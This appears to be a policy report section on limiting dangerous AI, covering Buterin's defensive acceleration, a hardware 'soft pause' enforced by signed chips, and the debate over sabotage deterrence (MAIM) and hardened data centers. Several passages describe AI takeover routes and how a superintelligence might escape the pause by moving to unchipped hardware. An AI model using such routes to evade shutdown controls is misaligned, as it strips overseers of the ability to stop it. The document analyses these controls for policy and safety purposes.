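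For computers, Buterin favors sandboxing, which isolates a compromised program from the rest of the machine, and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. His tools for judging information include prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X when users who usually disagree find them helpful.

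Buterin also wants these defenses to spread power, because he thinks the people who run a central defense can become dangerous themselves. When attacking is easy, he expects someone to offer protection and then keep control permanently. He imagines everyone wearing a device that uploads video and audio for machines to monitor. That might stop some attacks, but whoever ran the system would have enormous power over everyone else. Air filters and secure phones protect people without giving anyone that power.

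He complains that secrecy has also damaged public trust in vaccines and other medical technology, so he prefers open designs that outsiders can check. Openness carries a risk in biology, because research that helps people defend against a germ may also help someone misuse it. Sharing designs for air filters is much safer than sharing experiments on viruses.

### The soft pause

Buterin's 2023 essay had no specific plan for slowing dangerous technology. In the follow-up, he considers what he would support if AI were very risky and superintelligence might be five years away. He starts with legal liability for those who use, supply or develop AI. He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give companies a strong reason to secure their computers and laboratories.

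If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. He would let computers run normally and use this "soft pause" only if AI systems close to superintelligence began doing things that risked catastrophic damage.

One way to do this is to register AI hardware and verify where it is. Buterin's more advanced version puts the control in the hardware:

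1. Manufacturers build a secure chip into industrial AI hardware but leave consumer devices alone.
2. Each week, the chip needs fresh digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.
3. If any signature is missing, the hardware stops.
4. The same signatures work for every machine, so the three bodies cannot keep one country's data centers running while they shut down another's.

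Buterin also suggests random inspections and perhaps a cryptographic proof that the signatures were posted on a public blockchain. The blockchain is optional, so the plan does not depend on his own industry.

The soft pause is a restraint agreement in this report's terms, and its shared signatures address the fear that made Rival refuse a deal in the first section. If both sides' hardware contained the chips, neither side could finish a dangerous project while the other's machines were off. The signatures would also make it harder to exempt the armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He contrasts this approach with export controls, which restrict only the other side, and with proposals to win the AI race and then force China to accept limits.

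Requiring three signatures may make a pause too easy to start, because any one body can cause it by withholding its signature. If each body independently had a 5 percent chance per year of doing so wrongly, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be about 14 percent a year. Hospitals and power companies that relied on AI would need a backup.

Old hardware is a bigger problem. Suppose manufacturers put the control in every new AI chip from today, the world's stock of chips doubles each year, and nobody scraps the old ones. The uncontrolled share would fall to 10 percent after 3.3 years and 1 percent after 6.6. If a crisis came in two years, a quarter of the chips could still run without signatures. Governments could speed this up by retiring or registering older chips, but they would have to start well before the crisis.

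More efficient software could also weaken the pause. If researchers made AI ten times as efficient, the remaining 10 percent of the hardware could do as much as all of it did before. Buterin accepts that the plan is a stopgap, since he expects a task that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.

### Whether good AI will beat bad AI

Some opponents of limits expect good AI to beat bad AI. They argue that responsible developers with the strongest systems can use them to detect and stop attacks, so slowing those developers mainly helps everyone else. Treasury Secretary Bessent applies this argument to nations when he claims that the American lead is the best defense against Chinese models. Bostrom's 2002 case for getting superintelligence early rests on a similar hope, although he did not conclude that limits on AI were harmful. Improve the News summarizes an anonymous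 argument about hands-on experience whose conclusion is that such limits are harmful.

Some other opponents of regulation give reasons that don't depend on defensive AI winning. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that regulating AI research could lead to "regulatory capture" and called some rival companies' attitude "incredibly arrogant", according to The Decoder. In TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, he objects to AI "controlled by a small number of companies", a worry close to Buterin's. The investor Ben Horowitz told a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating math, as a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026) recounts.

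Buterin rejects the assumption behind the stronger claim. He wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". In 2023 he worried that the strongest AI might improve itself so quickly that no other system could restrain it. If so, competing AIs would protect people only until one became much stronger than the rest.

Vitalik Buterin has debated Guillaume Verdon, a leading supporter of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, which uses Verdon's online name, describes e/acc as "pushing progress forward as quickly as possible" and defensive acceleration, or d/acc, as a more careful approach meant to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Supporters of e/acc have much more reason to oppose a pause than supporters of d/acc.

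The argument that good AI can defend against bad AI is strongest where defenders can act first and with little effort, as when a company uses AI to fix its software before releasing it. It is weaker for biological attacks, because even if an AI could design a vaccine in a day, manufacturing it and vaccinating a whole population would take much longer. The argument also requires the good AI to be reliable and controlled by people who can be trusted, and officials in Washington and Beijing would probably disagree about who those people are.

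### Objections to relying on defense

The criticism of his 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling was that defenses may arrive too late. AI safety advocates told him that the plan would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that strong AI might be only three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. His answer is the soft pause, but if clean air and secure software need ten years to spread and superintelligence is six years away, a two-year pause would still leave these defenses two years late.

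Buterin argues that a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That is plausible for designing a vaccine but much less so for refitting millions of buildings. An essay described in Axios' *First look* (2026) asks for much more time, recommending a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. One of its supporters spoke of spreading the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade. Whether the delay is short or long, governments would get more from it if they had already begun work on the defenses.

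Some threats may also favor attackers however hard defenders work. Buterin considers three ways an AI might take over, and proposes a defense against each: hacking computers, releasing a plague, and persuading people to trust it or distrust each other. If each defense had an independent 90 percent chance of stopping an attack, the chance that all three held would be about 73 percent. An attacker could also concentrate on the weakest defense, so excellent computer security would do little to protect a country with poor defenses against disease.

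A superintelligent system might find a fourth way that nobody had prepared for. Buterin replies that cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether people win a fast contest with a runaway AI. His design helps because people only have to stop signing, while the AI would need to keep all three bodies signing or forge their signatures. But the hardware could run for up to a week after the last signatures, and a sufficiently capable AI might need less time or move to machines without the chip. The pause would be far more useful in response to early warning signs than against a superintelligence already trying to escape.

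Funding defense can also give governments an excuse to avoid harder choices, and the soft pause could become such an excuse. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centers. Buterin replied that it would be more useful to develop the ability to cut computing power at a critical moment. Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* presented this as an argument against slowing AI now, but a copy of the post in energys@Brenda's *Vitalik* (2026) begins with "slowdown gud" as a point in the proposal's favor. Buterin also liked the idea of treating very large computing clusters differently from consumer hardware, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025).

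Buterin was weighing two kinds of restraint, not rejecting limits because a defense was coming. But a politician could easily cite a future pause button as a reason not to slow down today, even though nobody has built one. The following March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for their moratorium (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Governments could adopt a moratorium much sooner than they could replace most of the world's AI chips, though Buterin doubted it would work.

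A critic quoted by Coinlive called the soft pause naive, saying it would need military enforcement that would never happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but said that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. His reply is fair, but it does not explain why the United States and China would accept the chips. Both would have to believe that the danger justified giving outsiders the power to switch off their data centers.

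The best reply to the worry about complacency is that agreements need defenses too. Defenses reduce the harm a violator can do, which can make a cautious government more willing to sign. They also protect against terrorists and accidents that no treaty between governments would stop. A government could still use defenses as an excuse, but less easily if it had promised in advance to use any extra time they provided for further safety work.

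### Which defenses a rival could accept

A defense's effect on an AI agreement depends on whether it threatens a rival, whether it needs frontier models, and whether its owner can give it away.

| Defense | Threat to a rival | Need for frontier models | Can the owner give it away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | Very small | None | Yes, both designs and equipment |
| Vaccines | Usually small, but secret research can look like weapons work | Helpful but not essential | Yes, though some research is too risky to publish |
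| Verified software | Small, mainly a loss of access for spies and hackers | Helpful for writing proofs | Yes, with proofs that anyone can check |
| Open tools for judging information | Small, unless one government controls them | None for basic versions | Yes |
| AI that finds software flaws | Large, because it can also help attackers | High for the best results | Patches are easy to share, but the model is not |
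| Missile interceptors | Large if they could weaken retaliation | None | Difficult, because sharing reveals weaknesses |

Clean air is the easiest of these to combine with limits on AI. Countries can install filters without training a more powerful model, and a filter in Chicago does not weaken anything China relies on to deter an attack. In theory, a country with filtered indoor air could use a biological weapon with less fear of infecting its own people, but sharing the filters would remove most of that advantage. Each country also benefits when the other's outbreaks stay small, because fewer infected travelers arrive.

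Another advantage of verified software is that the recipient does not have to trust the giver. Chinese engineers could run their own checker on a proof written in the United States, whereas Gorbachev had no way to test Reagan's promise to share a missile shield. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may omit an important requirement, and faulty hardware can undermine a correct program. Better software would also protect military networks, so a government that depended on hacking them might object to losing access.

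Neither air filters nor missile interceptors need frontier AI, so a cap on AI models would not restrict them. But interceptors can weaken retaliation and are hard to share, so a country might welcome its rival's air filters and still build more missiles in response to its rival's interceptors.

Even a harmless defense can make a government overconfident. Clean air would not stop an AI from attacking a power grid, and a government that treated clean air as a general solution to AI risk might refuse limits it still needed.

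### Programs and money in 2026

Much of the work labeled d/acc comes from private funders and small organizations. Balvi, a fund that began with a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, supports open-source work on vaccines, disease detection and cleaner air. The startup investor Entrepreneur First has a def/acc program, which the careers organization 80,000 Hours promoted alongside an interview with Buterin. Governments also pay for vaccines and cybersecurity without using the label, so these programs are only a small part of spending on such defenses.

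Some projects meet only half of Buterin's definition. In December 2025, the AI company OpenLedger and the Cambridge Centre for Blockchain Research announced a $5 million program for decentralized AI, according to Basu. The program might spread power, but decentralized AI could help attackers as easily as defenders. Congress provided over a thousand times as much money, $5.6 billion, for space-based missile interceptors in 2025.

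Open defenses are hard to fund because people benefit whether or not they pay. In early 2025, Buterin acknowledged in *d/acc* that the leading projects in vaccines and several other areas were still proprietary. Under his proposed remedy, deep funding, jurors compare pairs of projects, and competing AI models extend their judgments to thousands of others. This could direct donations to neglected software that many programs depend on, but it would not raise the money to put filters in every school and hospital.

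## Hardened data centers and deterrence by threat of sabotage

Protecting the data centers that train frontier AI may make other countries less safe, which installing air filters does not. Under one theory of how the United States and China could avoid a race to superintelligence, each would hold back because the other could sabotage its project. A country that made its data centers and models safe from sabotage would lose that reason to hold back, and its rival might object much as Gorbachev objected to SDI.

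### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published the theory in 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War name for mutual nuclear vulnerability.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. A state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop any attempt to build superintelligence, and at present they probably can. Frontier AI needs very large data centers that are hard to hide, the supply of advanced chips is fragile, and security at most laboratories is poor. A state that understands this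 should expect a bid for dominance to fail.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, identifies an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers, as the activity most worth deterring. Rivals would respond in steps, from covert interference to open attack, to give the other side chances to back down. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, this sabotage would come before the rival finished its project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

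In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney points out that MAIM is both a prediction that states will threaten each other's projects, whatever anyone advises, and a recommendation that they keep those projects vulnerable and make the threats more orderly. MAIM is not a restraint agreement, since nobody has to sign anything, but its proponents hope that the threats would push states toward an agreement with verification.

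### Why the threat needs vulnerable data centers

Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to a state, mutual restraint is worth 50, and a bid for dominance that ends in sabotage is worth 20. If s is the chance that sabotage succeeds, a bid is worth 100 − 80s on average, which is less than the value of restraint only if s is above 62.5 percent. Protection that cut s from 80 to 50 percent would raise the value of a bid from 36 to 60, so the state would go ahead even though sabotage would still work half the time.

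The protection therefore plays the part that interceptors around cities play in nuclear deterrence, and like them it can cause trouble without being perfect.

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone even without such protection. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack. If so, a failed bid in the example is worth 50, the same as holding back, and trying is better whenever there is any chance of success. To deter a state, sabotage would have to do further harm, such as leaving it behind a rival whose own program was intact. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined state, because that state would have to spend on protection what it could have spent on research.

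The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt to superintelligence development, thinks sabotage would only cause delay, because developers can rebuild or return to an earlier version of a model. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) reports that in two tabletop exercises the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. However, a delay may be enough for a state whose concern is its rival's lead. A six-month delay erases a six-month lead, provided that the follower's own work continues. The follower would have to sabotage the leader again whenever a new gap opened.

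Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working as predicted. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, but they illustrate how much MAIM depends on how well data centers are protected. If hardening halved the chance that the United States would back down, the total would fall to about 13 percent, and it would fall further if China also saw less point in trying to delay American development.

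### Which protections fit the scheme

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not want AI projects left open to everyone. Their strategy also includes keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. They object to hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and they want data centers built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Delaney argues that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not pursue "cybersecurity level 5", the highest level on a security scale for AI companies, meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Those who prefer the race should, in Delaney's view, harden data centers in advance and learn to spread training over many sites.

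| Protection | What it is good for | Effect on the threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Security against criminals and terrorists | Keeps dangerous models out of their hands | Small |
| Sites far from cities | Fewer deaths in an attack | Makes the threat more believable |
| Security against the most capable states | Prevents theft by foreign spies | Removes many of the less violent options |
| Underground or dispersed computing | Lets a project survive an attack | Weakens it, and makes inspection harder |
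| A promise of severe retaliation | Discourages attackers | Weakens it without changing the data center |

It would be difficult to hold data centers at the level of security that suits deterrence by sabotage. A company cannot leave a weakness for Chinese intelligence alone, because criminals and other governments may find it too. AI-assisted patching will probably make data centers harder to enter even if nobody intends to undermine deterrence. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is another reason for strong security, since barriers against intruders can also help contain AI agents.

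In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a defender of MAIM wrote that stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That may be true when the rival government steals it, but a stolen model can be copied and sold, and a terrorist group that obtained it would have no stake in the balance between the United States and China.

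Protecting AI projects against sabotage but not against missiles might be worse than not protecting them at all. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival that could no longer slow a project quietly would have to accept it or risk war.

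Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which hardened its projects and refused all talks would confirm its "belligerent intentions". Refusing to talk is reasonable evidence of such intentions, but hardening is much weaker evidence. A government might harden its data centers because it feared thieves, or because it expected an attack from a country with little AI of its own. A rule that treats protection as a sign of aggression would make the security dilemma worse.

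### Knowing when to act

A rival has to know how close a project is to superintelligence before deciding whether to sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centers is not enough, because better algorithms can matter just as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. Spies could also overestimate a project's progress if they misread chips stockpiled for an ordinary cloud service as preparation for a breakthrough.

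False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that one in 100 large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and that spies recognize a real bid 90 percent of the time but wrongly flag 5 percent of the other projects. For every 100 projects, they would raise about six alarms, and about five would be false. Arnold adds that a state that expects to be attacked by mistake may decide to attack first.

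It is also unclear when a rival should act. Wildeford and Delaney note that a nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Even the change from AI-assisted to fully automated research may not happen on an obvious date.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. This is modest evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons for leaving the grid alone, and a national blackout is far easier to recognize than progress inside a laboratory.

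MIRI argues that the proposal is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspection, but the threat isn't credible until the state making it can see what its rival is doing. Ordinary spying could provide that visibility while companies' security remains poor, but it would become less useful as their security improved, so better protection would undermine the scheme in this way too.

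Sabotage could also start the war the scheme is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, so China might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

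Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. They have a point, since two governments racing in secret would be suspicious of each other under any doctrine. But MAIM would also make it more acceptable to attack a rival's data centers, a change in norms that Hendrycks and Khoja want, and this could make an attack based on a false alarm more likely.

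### The case for hardening

Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite policy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect and disperse its own data centers. A related RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of AI development.

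These proposals are the closest AI equivalent to choosing defenses over negotiated limits. Analysts proposed them, not a government, and Mazarr does want restraint in how countries use their AI. But a government that believed it could withstand a rival's AI progress would have less reason to negotiate a slowdown, and it would be relying on protection that nobody has built at the necessary scale.

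Mazarr thinks MAIM misreads the Cold War. He argues that peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked, so he compares hardened data centers to protected retaliatory forces. On this view, hardening a data center is more like placing interceptors around missile silos than around cities.

The right comparison depends on how suddenly AI could make one country dominant. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. New discoveries would still need testing and manufacturing. In that case, no data center would be worth starting a war over, and hardening would reassure both sides. If instead a few months of automated research could produce a decisive lead, a hardened data center would let its owner finish the work safe from sabotage. Mazarr grants that beliefs matter as much as the facts, so hardening could still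 provoke a government that expected a sudden jump.

### Whether inspection would remove the conflict

An agreement with inspections would remove part of the conflict, because governments would no longer need to spy on each other's laboratories to learn whether a project was dangerous. Companies could then protect their models from thieves without alarming anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. MIRI would set limits at an earlier stage, on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. Inspectors could observe these activities more easily, but limiting them would also delay some of AI's benefits.

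Enforcement is harder, because a state could expel the inspectors and finish its project behind the protection that the agreement had allowed. States might therefore agree to keep their computing in a few large sites above ground, as the commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article proposed. Buterin's soft pause would also let states halt a project without attacking it, if both countries had installed the necessary chips.

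The other side could also respond by resuming its own work. If both countries had stopped at the same point, the one that restarted a month later would be about a month behind. The prospect of a renewed race might then be enough to discourage cheating, especially if the two states face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. It would not be enough if a one-month lead could become permanent.

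*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public commitment to make any country that breaks an AI agreement lose more from punishment than it gained. Hardened data centers would not protect a country from penalties such as trade sanctions. However, a country that controls a superintelligence might be too powerful to punish. The proposal relies partly on the future AI itself to treat the commitment as guidance, which is a weak safeguard if the AI obeys only the country that built it.

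Inspection would bring back the problem Coe and Vaynman described, since inspectors might also learn how to disable a data center. Supporters of MAIM might welcome this, but the inspected country would not. It would be more likely to admit inspectors if it could protect the site against what they learned, so an agreement may need stronger security in some places and limits on hardening in others.

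### Where the nuclear comparison fails

No one has shown that sabotage can stop a superpower's AI program the way Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons could do. Stuxnet, the best-known cyber operation against Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected, according to MIRI. Wildeford and Delaney write that governments do not yet act as MAIM predicts, so the argument about hardened data centers concerns a deterrent that may never exist.

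The two sides also have no agreed measure of strength, whereas American and Soviet negotiators could count launchers. Even after American aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, some officials in Washington doubted the result. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that evidence of the first superintelligence will be less clear. The two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead and whether a new layer of protection has changed the balance.

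Governments decided where to put missile interceptors and could trade them away in a treaty, but private companies own most of the relevant data centers and models. An AI company has its own reasons to want the best security it can afford, including protection from competitors, and would probably resist an order to remain vulnerable to a foreign state. Even if the US government promised China not to harden government projects, American companies could still harden theirs.
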